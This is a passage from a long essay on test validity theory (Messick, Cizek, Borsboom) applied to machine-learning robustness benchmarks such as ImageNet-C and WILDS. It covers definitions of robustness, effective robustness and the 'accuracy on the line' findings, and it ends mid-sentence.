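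Shepard supports this with an argument from Lee Cronbach about hiring. A test might correctly predict which applicants will do well in a job, even though a short training course would greatly improve the performance of those with low scores. Relying on the prediction may then be unfair to the applicants and wasteful for the employer. Similarly, a tumour detector could score badly at a new hospital but do well after training on a few hundred local slides. The low score would be accurate, but rejecting the detector because of it could still be a mistake.

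Some specialists object that including values and consequences makes validity too burdensome a concept. Messick answers that testing always involved values and that his account only opens them to debate, but this does not reduce the amount of work. To address that practical problem, Shepard (2016) recommends the approach of Michael Kane, another validity theorist, in which testers write out the argument from score to decision and investigate the claims that matter most, including those about consequences. Messick thinks this is helpful but warns that the written argument may leave out an assumption. For example, Kane's own analysis of the algebra placement test did not examine whether a total score was appropriate.

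Borsboom's more basic objection is that, under the causal definition, nothing people do with the scores afterwards can change a test's validity. Borsboom and his colleague Gideon Mellenbergh accept that validity matters when people use tests for selection or to change society, but deny that validity alone can justify those uses. Messick would agree with that denial, but he calls the whole justification "validity", while Borsboom reserves the word for the measurement.

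Even on Borsboom's definition, consequences can be evidence of what causes the scores. In the psychologist Robert Guion's version of the arm-length example, men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line. The line was so close that the men, who had longer arms on average, were too cramped to work quickly, so more men than women failed the test. That difference in failure rates was a consequence of the test, and it also showed that arm length was affecting a score meant to reflect packing speed.

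### Two questions or one judgement

In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek wants to ask first what the scores mean and then, as a completely separate question, whether anyone should use them for a given purpose. Evidence on one question cannot make up for a lack of evidence on the other. His example is an American end-of-course biology test. Proof that the test questions match the syllabus supports the claim that the test measures knowledge of biology, but does not show that schools should withhold diplomas from pupils who fail. If requiring the test led more pupils to stay in school, that would not show that the test questions match the syllabus.

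Cizek still wants consequences to be studied. He complains that powerful or well-funded groups often settle how tests are used, and wants studies of use to become as rigorous as studies of what scores mean. In his scheme, testers first validate the interpretation of the scores, which is necessary but never sufficient to justify a use. They then justify the use with evidence on its consequences, costs, alternatives and fairness. He suggests borrowing methods from programme evaluation, the field that studies whether public programmes work.

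Cizek's strongest evidence against Messick is that, as far as he can tell, nobody has ever produced the single integrated judgement that Messick's definition calls for. Such a judgement may be impossible, as Cizek concludes, but Shepard (1993) had suggested that old habits, the apparent complexity of the task and a lack of worked examples could explain its absence. She offered some examples herself, on the use of the SAT in college admissions, of an aptitude test in job referrals, and of tests that place children in special education or an extra year of kindergarten.

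The biology example shows that strong evidence on meaning should not offset weak evidence on use. It does not show that meaning and use need separate names either. Messick can accept this, because the requirements in his table are cumulative. A doctor deciding whether to operate also combines different kinds of evidence, but an accurate diagnosis does not make up for a dangerous procedure. Shepard, who otherwise sides with Messick, thinks the table was a mistake because it encouraged people to separate things that belong together.

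Cizek thinks it is rare for consequences to reveal something about meaning, as they do in the golf ball case. That may be true of examinations, but it is less plausible for robustness benchmarks. The most important consequence for a hospital is whether a model with a high score keeps working there. If many such models fail, the failures harm patients and are also direct evidence that high scores do not reflect robustness in that hospital's conditions. Cizek would treat the rate of wrong approvals as part of the justification of use, but an evaluator who treated it only that way might miss the best available evidence about what the benchmark measures.

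Other effects fit his division well. A robustness leaderboard might lead companies to buy more computing power or researchers to neglect problems that have no leaderboard. These effects may be important, but they provide little evidence about whether the scores measure robustness.

### The profession's position and its practice

The 2014 *Standards* takes a position close to Messick's. It treats evidence about unintended consequences as relevant to validity only when those consequences can be traced to a source of invalidity. One of its examples is a hiring test that members of one group pass less often than members of other groups. If the groups differ in skills that the job requires, and the test measures only those skills, the difference in hiring rates does not make the interpretation of the scores invalid. The interpretation is invalid if the test demands sophisticated reading for a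 job that requires very little, even if scores are positively correlated with job performance. It is also invalid if the test omits relevant skills that would have been easy to assess and on which the groups differ less.

Another example in the handbook is a personality test that predicts job performance but strikes some applicants as an invasion of privacy, leaving them with a bad opinion of the employer. This harm does not make the test's predictions less accurate, so it does not affect validity. The employer may still drop the test, and another employer with the same evidence may keep it. On this account, a justified use requires validity evidence, but the final decision also depends on costs, benefits and the law.

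The handbook treats claims of benefit separately, and it makes whoever asserts a claim responsible for supporting it. The developer of a school-readiness test has to show that it measures readiness skills. A school district that uses the test to delay children's entry has to evaluate that policy. Anyone who says that testing will motivate pupils or improve teaching has to supply evidence, because these claims go beyond what the scores mean. Applied to WILDS, this would require its designers to show that its shifts resemble those in practice, and a hospital to show that choosing a model by its WILDS score improves care.

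A briefing on the 2014 edition, AERA's *Standards for Education and Psychological Testing*, describes the treatment of validity as largely unchanged, except that the edition clarifies how consequences bear on the reasoning behind a test's use. The dispute has continued. Center for Assessment's *Advancing Contemporary Validity Theory and Practice* (2022) reports that Cizek publicly debated two people at NCME's conference that year. The two were then writing the validity chapter for a new edition of *Educational Measurement*, the reference work in which Messick's 1989 chapter appeared. One of them writes that he and Cizek have long disagreed about the role of consequences.

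Test developers and users have followed neither side's advice. In 2008 Cizek and colleagues examined the 2005 *Mental Measurements Yearbook*, which summarises the validity evidence for hundreds of published tests, and found almost no evidence on consequences. The 1999 edition of the handbook had already listed consequences as one of five sources of validity evidence. Cizek and colleagues inferred that test developers and users reject the idea. Messick's defenders reply that most of them do not know about it or have misunderstood it. The missing evidence does not show which explanation is right, and it could also be missing because studying consequences is slow and expensive. Moving consequences under a different heading, as Cizek proposes, would therefore not be enough to get anyone to study them.

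### Three cases about models

The hypothetical cases below show where the theories lead to different conclusions. In the first, a benchmark correctly shows that a face recognition model stays accurate in poor light and at unusual camera angles. A police force chooses the model for that reason and uses it to identify people at peaceful protests, some of whom stop attending. The harm occurs because the score is right. By the attribution condition, it is a problem of policy, and improving the benchmark would not remove it and might even help the police find a more effective model. Borsboom would also find no fault with the benchmark, and Cizek would call the score's meaning well supported and its use unjustified. Shepard would look at what people claimed for the testing. If its promoters had said that choosing models by this score would benefit the public, the protesters' experience would be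 evidence against that claim.

The verdict changes if the police force takes the score to mean more than it does. Suppose the benchmark includes few older people, but the force reads "robust" as "accurate for every resident". If the model then misidentifies older people, the resulting wrongful arrests stem from construct underrepresentation, because the score leaves out part of what the force took it to cover. The broader the interpretation, the more harms count against validity under the attribution condition. Benchmark designers can therefore escape some criticism by making narrower claims. This defence is fair if users also adopt those claims, but weak if the benchmark's name and publicity suggest broader ones.

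In another case, inaccurate scores do good. A scanner mark in a benchmark of tissue slides often reveals the answer, so models that detect the mark rank highest. The leaderboard attracts attention, and a dozen hospitals agree to share their slides, which improves the next generation of tumour detectors. This benefit does not make the scores valid as measures of robustness. Messick requires construct validity for every use, and for Cizek a use that depends on what the scores mean fails at the first stage. Messick states the attribution condition only for harms, but the same reasoning applies to benefits. A good effect supports an interpretation only if it occurred because the scores reflect the construct. Here the hospitals would have shared their slides even if the ranking had been random. The organisers could still justify publishing the leaderboard as a way to get hospitals to share data,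 a different use that does not depend on the ranking being right.

The remaining case is harm from misuse. Suppose the makers of an X-ray benchmark state that it is for comparing training methods and should not be used to approve a model for patients. A clinic uses it for that anyway, and the model fails. In a 1998 article, Messick excluded the effects of misuse from the consequences that bear on validity, which seems reasonable because test makers cannot anticipate everything that people might do with a score. The failure at the clinic does not affect the makers' claim about training methods. But the clinic also claimed that a high score shows a model to be safe for its patients, and that claim was invalid. The 2014 *Standards* places the burden of proof on a user who departs from the developer's interpretation. Excluding misuse therefore settles who is at fault, but the clinic's inference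 is still invalid.

It can be hard to say what counts as misuse. Some of Messick's defenders have included the financial penalties that American schools faced for low test results under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, although lawmakers intended those penalties. If a benchmark comes to be used mainly in a way its makers advise against, their warning is a poor reason to leave the effects of that use out of the evaluation. The warning carries even less weight if they recommend the benchmark for similar purposes elsewhere. The designers of ImageNet-C, for example, could hardly call it misuse to consult its scores when choosing a classifier for a safety-critical system, since they suggest that use themselves. But a company would misuse the benchmark if it trained on the test corruptions, against the designers' request, and then advertised its low error. Its score would also be invalid as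 evidence of robustness to unfamiliar corruptions.

### The idea in machine learning

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, introduced many machine-learning researchers to consequential validity. Like Messick, they treat it as part of construct validity, listing it as one of seven aspects. They also repeat his reason for including it, that the values reflected in the consequences of a measurement both come from and contribute to people's understanding of the construct. But they hold that nobody should use measurements in a context where doing so would compromise values that people want to uphold. Unlike Messick's rule, theirs applies whether or not the harm comes from a flaw in the measurement.

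*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a framework for judging claims about AI systems, moves further from Messick. It treats consequential validity as one of five kinds of validity, alongside content, criterion, construct and external validity. Messick had objected to this kind of separation. In the paper, consequential validity concerns the real-world impact of interpreting and using an evaluation, so it too covers effects from any cause.

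The broader versions have an advantage in a field where benchmark designers rarely look at effects. A designer who asks only about flaws in the scores could overlook the protesters in the face recognition example, whereas one who follows Jacobs and Wallach's rule would notice them immediately. However, designers can no longer tell from the label "low consequential validity" what to repair. For the face recognition benchmark, the label would cover both the arrests of older people, whom the benchmark underrepresents, and the surveillance of protesters whom the model identifies correctly. Adding photographs of older people would help with the arrests, but the surveillance would continue until somebody restricted what the police may do with the model.

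## Robustness as the property being measured

Researchers have not agreed on what robustness includes, so it is hard to judge whether a benchmark leaves part of it out. In everyday use, robustness sounds like a general quality, as when people call someone with a strong immune system robust. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that such claims are hard to test because they don't specify what the person or machine is supposed to withstand. They also point out that the word is missing from the indexes of three leading machine-learning textbooks.

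### What a claim of robustness has to specify

Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as a relation with four parts. The target is the thing that should stay stable, such as a classifier's accuracy. The modifier is the thing that changes, such as the scanner that produces the images. The domain is the range of changes the claim covers, for example three particular scanners. The tolerance is the largest acceptable change in the target. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M over a domain D with tolerance α if

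d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D

Here "do" marks an intervention that sets the modifier to m, and d is the distance between the target's original value and its value afterward. Nobody has to carry out the intervention, because the claim is about what would happen if someone did. As written, the formula also counts an improvement as a change, but an accuracy benchmark would normally consider only drops.

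Whether a classifier is robust depends on the domain and the tolerance specified. Suppose an X-ray classifier is right on 90% of images from its usual scanner and on 88%, 87% and 79% of images from three others. If the tolerance is a 5-point drop in accuracy, the classifier is robust over the first two of those other scanners but not over all three. If the tolerance is 12 points, it is robust over all three.

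The definition is strict, because a single failure within the domain refutes the claim, even if the failing scanner produces only 1% of a hospital's images. It also makes robustness relative to a chosen domain. Freiesleben and Grote reject a universal domain because theorems in learning theory show that every model performs badly on some distribution. No model is therefore "robust to distribution shift" without a limit on the shift. A classifier that guesses at random could easily meet the definition, because its accuracy is already at chance. They reply that it makes sense to ask about robustness only for models that already work well on in-distribution data.

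Robustness can be measured for a classifier's accuracy or for its individual predictions. If a classifier is right about 80 of 100 photographs both before and after somebody adds fog, its accuracy has not changed. But the 20 it gets wrong might be different photographs, in which case 40 of its answers have gone from right to wrong or the reverse, and its individual predictions would not be robust to the fog. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues that the usual reliance on accuracy and similar metrics lacks a theoretical justification, and proposes a different measure.

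The table rewrites two claims of a kind that people often base on benchmark scores.

| | "This classifier is robust to common corruptions" (ImageNet-C) | "This training method is robust to a change of hospital" (tumour detection in WILDS) |
|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Accuracy of one trained classifier on ImageNet's validation images | Average accuracy of the detectors that the method produces |
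| **Modifier** | Damage to the image | The hospital that supplies the slides |
| **Domain** | 15 corruptions at five levels of severity | One hospital absent from the training data |
| **Tolerance** | Not stated | Not stated |

With a tolerance of 10 points, the first claim becomes that this classifier loses at most 10 points of accuracy under each of the 15 corruptions at each of the five severities. Mean corruption error cannot establish this because it is an average. A classifier with 80% accuracy on clean images might score 72% in 74 of the 75 conditions and 30% in the last. Its average loss would be 8.6 points, but the claim would be false because it loses 50 points in the last condition.

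The second claim becomes: "When slides come from the test hospital instead of the training hospitals, detectors trained by this method lose at most 10 points on average." This is false for ordinary training, since Koh and colleagues' detectors lost 22.9 points. The rewritten claim is about the training method. A particular detector might be more or less robust than the average, because accuracy at the new hospital varied considerably between training runs. The rewritten claim also covers only one change of hospital, although the original wording suggests any change.

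Effective robustness measures a model's accuracy above the trend among other models. This differs from whether the model's loss of accuracy stays within a tolerance. In Taori and colleagues' hypothetical example, model A loses 5 points under a shift and model B loses 14. If the tolerance is 10 points, A is robust and B is not, regardless of how other models perform. But the effective robustness of both would change if researchers fitted the trend to a different set of models. A model that loses very little accuracy can also have an effective robustness of zero, if it lies exactly on the trend.

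### One property or many

Freiesleben and Grote argue that the various kinds of robustness all fit their definition, so "robustness" is not just an umbrella term for unrelated phenomena. But a model with one kind of robustness may lack another, even though both fit the definition, just as a patient who tolerates heat may not tolerate penicillin. A single score for general robustness therefore needs evidence that models which withstand one sort of change tend to withstand others.

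Taori and colleagues looked for such evidence in 2020 by testing 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The classifiers included 78 standard models, 86 intended to be more robust, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet's usual training set contains. The synthetic shifts were 38 image corruptions, changes of artistic style, and adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image chosen by an algorithm to cause a mistake. The seven natural shifts included ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and sets of neighbouring video frames. People had checked the labels in the natural test sets, so an ideal classifier should have lost little or no accuracy on them.

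Excluding standard models, Taori and colleagues compared effective robustness on synthetic shifts with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Even for corruptions, one score accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the other. Comparisons with the other natural shifts led to similar conclusions. These results are fairly strong evidence against Hendrycks and Dietterich's expectation that progress on ImageNet-C would indicate general gains in robustness.

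The correlations may understate the connection, because effective robustness on ImageNetV2 hardly varied among accurate models. Even the notable exceptions were only 1 or 2 points above the trend, which left little variation for another score to predict. Some methods did carry over to other natural shifts. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes, a combination of two methods that train on altered images gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. One model trained against adversarial attacks reached 22.7 points, and its accuracy on the renditions was 5.7 points higher than that of the same model without this training.

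Results on video frames were more mixed. Taori and colleagues scored each model on its worst frame in each group of near-identical neighbours. Models trained against adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on the other. But adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary version on the worst frames of the first dataset. Their accuracy varied less from frame to frame but started much lower.

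Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and blur, predicted natural robustness better than the average over corruptions did. But training models on those corruptions did not make them substantially more robust to new datasets, so the link was probably not causal. More training data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, and it did not always work. One model trained on 300 million images was slightly below the trend on ImageNetV2, while the model that benefited most from extra data dropped 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6.

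Larger pretrained models soon improved on these results. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million images with accompanying text and could classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels. The best CLIP model matched an ordinary ResNet-101 on the standard test, at 76.2%, but scored 72.3% on ObjectNet, where the ResNet scored 32.6%, and 70.1% on ImageNetV2, where the ResNet scored 64.3%. The gain was about 40 points on one natural shift and 6 on the other, which is hard to reconcile with each model having a single level of robustness.

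CLIP also made it less clear what the scores measure. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, attributed CLIP's advantage mainly to the diversity of its training images. A collection that large probably includes many household objects seen from odd angles. ObjectNet may therefore be a large shift for the ResNet and a small one for CLIP, in which case the two scores would measure responses to different amounts of change. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, cite a related finding from 2023 that rankings stay stable across test sets only if all the models learned from the same data.

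The evidence favours treating robustness as several partly overlapping properties and specifying which one a score measures. ImageNet-C can support the claim that a model is "robust to image corruption", but calling the model simply "robust" requires further evidence connecting corruption to the changes that matter to the user.

### Models as test-takers

Applying validity theory to any of these scores assumes that a benchmark resembles a psychological test. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's comparison, the model corresponds to the test taker, each labelled example to a test item, and the model's accuracy to the test taker's score. In both cases, people use the score to draw conclusions that go beyond the items.

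Methods for analysing test items transfer well to benchmarks. Testers calculate each item's difficulty and its discrimination, which is how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If the best classifiers get an image "wrong" and the worst get it "right", the label may be a mistake. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes a collection of more than 10.7 million responses to 160,000 benchmark items that makes such checks possible. It also warns that some of these methods rest on statistical assumptions that AI systems may violate, and that there are often few AI models to analyse. Datasets in the collection cover between 11 and 252 models each.

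The analogy with examinations is weaker for the test-takers, because models can be designed for the test, whereas students can only prepare for it. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that researchers adopted dropout and batch normalisation, two standard training techniques, because they improved results on ImageNet. Even if no developer trains on the test images, years of keeping whatever raises the score can produce models better suited to the benchmark than to the task.

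How much this inflates scores is uncertain. In Recht and colleagues' repetition of ImageNet, the accuracy gap between old and new test images was smaller for more accurate recent models. One would expect the gap to grow if researchers had been fitting their methods to the old images. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for a similar effect in newer AI models by comparing estimates of their general capabilities from two kinds of benchmarks, those on which leading companies publish results and others. It found no statistically significant sign that developers optimise for the first kind or report scores selectively. This is only mild reassurance, because the comparison would miss any optimisation that raised scores on both kinds equally.

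Another difference is that models have no natural population. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that validating a human test requires a sample that represents the people it is for, such as English-speaking adults. It is unclear what population a sample of classifiers should represent, or whether it should include models nobody has built yet. Public leaderboards are a poor substitute for a representative sample. In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues analyse more than 4,000 language models from one leaderboard and point out that many entries are modified or merged versions of a few base models.

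Such family ties make a sample much less informative than its size suggests. If n models fall into families of k members, and the scores of models in the same family correlate at r, then for estimating an average score the sample is worth roughly

n / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

independent models. With 100 models in five families of 20 and a correlation of 0.8, that comes to about six. Correlations between tests also depend on which models researchers include. Taori and colleagues' figure of 0.24 describes their collection of ImageNet classifiers, and a different collection might give a different figure.

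Humans and models may also reach the same answer by different processes, as when a classifier recognises a landbird by its background. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes how researchers asked models to choose between two outcomes of a moral dilemma. Relabelling the outcomes from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many choices. The models were responding at least partly to the labels, though the same answers from a person might suggest ethical preferences.

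Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests to measure human-like traits in AI systems. They compare the practice to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which may display a number although the robot has no pulse. A central requirement in their argument is measurement invariance. If X is the answer to an item, ξ the level of the trait and g the group a test-taker belongs to, then

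F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where F is the distribution of answers. In words, test-takers with the same level of the trait should have the same chance of each answer, whatever group they come from. If this fails, a difference in scores may not reflect a difference in the trait.

Invariance can fail between two models as well as between a model and a person. Suppose two classifiers are equally robust across all kinds of bad weather, but one was trained on thousands of foggy photographs. It will do better on the foggy items, so a benchmark with a lot of fog will rank it higher. For this reason, Sühr and colleagues accept benchmarks as a way to rank models trained on the same data but doubt that the scores measure a trait.

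Freiesleben and Zezulka agree that researchers should not simply give human tests to language models, but they reply that researchers can keep the methods used to validate those tests. Validity concerns the inference from a score to a conclusion, and anyone who draws such an inference needs to justify it, whether the score came from a child, a classifier or a thermometer. Sühr and colleagues largely accept this, since they recommend the testing profession's *Standards* as a possible model for machine learning.

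The remaining disagreement is about which techniques also work for machine learning. Those that depend on a population are the most doubtful. A school can tell parents that their child did better than 85% of pupils of the same age, but "better than 85% of classifiers" means little because anyone can change the percentage by uploading more classifiers. Effective robustness has the same weakness, because its baseline depends on which models researchers happened to include. Freiesleben and Grote's definition avoids this problem because it compares a model with itself under different conditions.

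### How often benchmarks define what they measure

To justify an inference about a property, researchers must define the property, but designers of language-model benchmarks often skip this step or rely on a disputed definition. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 such benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They started with 46,114 papers, filtered them by keyword and with the help of a language model, and had 29 specialists read and code those that remained.

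Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the property they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested and the rest to be widely agreed. Readers can still use a contested definition to interpret the score, so it is a much smaller fault than having no definition. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended property, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

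These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two people coded the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also excluded benchmarks that companies published outside conferences, and it does not give separate figures for robustness.

Vague definitions may have practical effects. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often rank models differently, possibly because their designers understand the concept in different ways. Two robustness benchmarks could disagree for the same reason if one tests performance in fog and the other in unfamiliar hospitals. Freiesleben and Grote's definition would expose that difference. It is also stricter than the standard in Bean and colleagues' review, which would count "stable accuracy under image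 corruption" as a definition of robustness even though it doesn't specify how severe the corruption may be or how much accuracy a robust model may lose.

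## How robustness scores relate to accuracy and to one another

Even when researchers disagree about what robustness is, they can check whether robustness scores behave like measures of one property that differs from accuracy. This takes both convergent evidence (measures of the same thing agree) and discriminant evidence (measures of different things differ). The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske combined the two in 1959, in a design that Desai and colleagues have adapted for AI benchmarks. Testers measure several traits by several methods and correlate all the results. Suppose a school assesses its pupils' anxiety and ambition, each with a questionnaire and with teachers' ratings. The two anxiety scores should agree closely, and more closely than the anxiety and ambition questionnaires agree with each other. Otherwise, the results would reflect how pupils fill in forms more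 than how anxious they are.

Robustness scores often fail on both counts: many follow ordinary accuracy closely, and they disagree with one another.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and compared their accuracy on in-distribution and shifted, or out-of-distribution (OOD), data. Existing theory limited the gap between the two accuracies but allowed wide scatter within that limit. For many shifts, however, the models fell almost exactly on a line when one accuracy was plotted against the other. The table gives R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

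| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) | A new test set built in the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | The test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 (WILDS) | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Animal photographs (WILDS), models pretrained on ImageNet | Photographs from new camera traps | 0.881 | 66 |
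| The same, models trained from scratch | Photographs from new camera traps | 0.536 | 63 |

On several of these shifts, Miller and colleagues also varied model size, training duration and the amount of training data. Each change moved models along the line but not off it.

The line is straight only after rescaling. An accuracy cannot rise above 100%, so a straight line between raw accuracies would eventually have to bend. Miller and colleagues used the probit transform Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy into a position on a normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 95% becomes 1.64. The relation is then

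Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + intercept

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a slope of 0.834 and an intercept of −0.228 for the line that predicts accuracy in artificial fog from accuracy on clear images, with both accuracies probit-transformed. A model with 80% accuracy on clear images should therefore get about 68% in fog, one with 90% about 80%, and one with 95% about 87%.

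Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simplified model of the data. Two classes form round clouds of points, and a linear classifier draws a boundary between them. Its accuracy is Φ(z), where z is the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary divided by the spread of the cloud. A shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. When the data have many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to run nearly parallel to the boundary, so this movement barely changes accuracy. The new value of z is then about (α/γ) × z, which gives a line with slope α/γ on the probit scale. The argument assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the features the classifier relies on, and the line can fail when they are related.

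When models fall close to the line, OOD accuracy fails the discriminant test as a measure of robustness, because it ranks ordinary models almost exactly as ID accuracy does. A tight line may also mean that the benchmark's shift is too mild to test robustness. Miller and colleagues point out that "robust" can simply mean "accurate on shifted data". In that sense the score is valid, but ordinary work on accuracy already improves it, and an ID test would give the same ranking with less effort. A clinic would still need the shifted data to learn how accurate a model is under the shift. Anyone who makes a stronger claim, such as that a training method improves robustness as something distinct from accuracy, has to show that the method's models lie above the line.

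Effective robustness, a model's height above the line, is meant to isolate that distinct property, but it is hard to measure reliably. Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for several shifts, all ordinarily trained models lie within one percentage point of the line. With 10,000 test images, sampling error can be nearly as large, so most differences in effective robustness between these models could be noise.

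A model can also rise above the line by getting worse, as Taori and colleagues warned. If half the answers of the CIFAR-10 model with 95% accuracy on clear images and 87.4% in fog were replaced with random guesses, which are right 10% of the time, its accuracies would fall to 52.5% and 48.7%. The line predicts 43.0% in fog for a model with 52.5% on clear images, so the model's effective robustness would rise from zero to +5.7 points. Miller and colleagues describe this method and know of no other way to depart substantially from the line on the closest-fitting shifts without extra training data. Taori and colleagues' relative robustness measure would reveal the damage, since accuracy in fog would fall by almost 39 points.

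### Exceptions to the line

The tumour-detection task in WILDS shows no clear linear relationship between accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at a new one. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the chance level, to 95% at the new hospital. The scores still varied widely when they averaged each model over ten training runs, so the variation was not only due to luck in training. Baek and colleagues reported an R² of 0.263 for this task. Testing at the new hospital therefore provides information that accuracy at the training hospitals does not.

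Simple random noise added to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as real images have, R² rose to 0.93. This supports their explanation, which predicts a line if the shift preserves the shape of the data clouds.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where the relation reverses. They took ten tumour-detection networks that differed only in the random seed of their original training, and retrained only the last layer of each many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, versions that were more accurate at the training hospitals tended to be less accurate at the new one. The pattern was clearer among 24,000 further versions trained with a method that pushes models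 to rely on different features. They also found inverse relations, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds.

Teney and colleagues attribute the trade-off to models that raise their ID accuracy by relying more on a spurious correlation, which then misleads them on shifted data. Earlier studies may have missed the trade-off because of the models they included. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions with ten passes of retraining, the downward slopes disappeared. Researchers commonly keep only the models with the highest ID accuracy, which discards the models that would reveal a trade-off. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how common such trade-offs are.

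Errors in the training labels can produce the same reversal. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was spuriously correlated with the label, and corrupted labels with a probability of one half. Among networks that had fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. The correlation between the two accuracies was positive when the labels were clean, and weakly positive when the networks had not fully memorised the noise. So much label noise is unusual, and the experiment does not show that the reversal is common.

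Their theorem for linear classifiers shows how many small errors add up. A model that memorises wrong labels gives some weight to nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. Suppose it uses n of them, with weights between τ and M. Let γ now stand for how strongly the average shift pushes against those weights, σ for the random variation in the shift, and C for the largest margin by which the model classifies any positive example. Under the theorem's conditions, the chance that the shift makes the model misclassify such an example is at least

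1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = n × (τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²)

With τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 2, the chance of an error is at least 22% with 8 nuisance features and at least 98% with 40. More training data does not necessarily help. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with noisy labels, larger datasets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

These exceptions mean that whether ID accuracy can stand in for a robustness score depends on the shift and on the models. Baek and colleagues offer a way to check without labelled data from the new setting. They count how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer, whether right or wrong. In the shifts they studied, agreement on ID data had a close linear relation to agreement on shifted data only where accuracy did too. The R² values were 0.998 for accuracy and 0.995 for agreement on the satellite images, and 0.263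 and 0.226 on the tumour slides. A hospital could run this check on its own unlabelled slides before trusting a model ranking from elsewhere.

### Which accuracy to control for

Effective robustness also depends on which test set counts as in-distribution. This choice mattered little when all the models were trained on ImageNet. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared ImageNet models with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models had higher effective robustness on ImageNetV2 when ImageNet was the in-distribution test set, but the ImageNet models mostly had higher effective robustness when that test set was drawn from YFCC. Each group looked more robust when the in-distribution test set came from the other group's data, because its accuracy on that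 set was lower, which lowered the accuracy predicted for it on the shifted images.

Shi and colleagues therefore predicted OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies at once, which replaces the line with a plane:

logit(expected OOD accuracy) = w₁ × logit(accuracy on ID set 1) + w₂ × logit(accuracy on ID set 2) + b

The logit is a rescaling similar to the probit. For models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, average effective robustness over four shifted test sets fell from 5.96 points to zero. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions, R² rose from 0.216 to 0.982. Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP-like models have no special effective robustness.

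That conclusion is narrower than it seems. If varied training images make a model better at recognising both captioned photographs and paintings, controlling for its accuracy on the photographs removes part of that benefit from the measured robustness. The plane suggests that these models gain no robustness beyond what their accuracy on both kinds of data would predict, but they are no worse at recognising paintings as a result. A museum choosing a classifier would still want the more accurate one. The method also requires knowing what every model was trained on, which companies often keep private. A claim that one model has more effective robustness than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the ID test sets and the models that define the baseline.

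### Disagreement between benchmarks

Convergent evidence is weak even among benchmarks designed for the same purpose. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) first compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods meant to stop models from relying on spurious correlations. Results on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA, where models classify hair colour in portraits, and negatively correlated with those on NICO++, a set of everyday objects, animals and plants in different contexts. The best method on Waterbirds, DFR, was second worst on NICO++. Scores varied about equally on these two benchmarks, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points, so the disagreement did not arise because one had become too easy to separate the methods.

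Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark of this kind:

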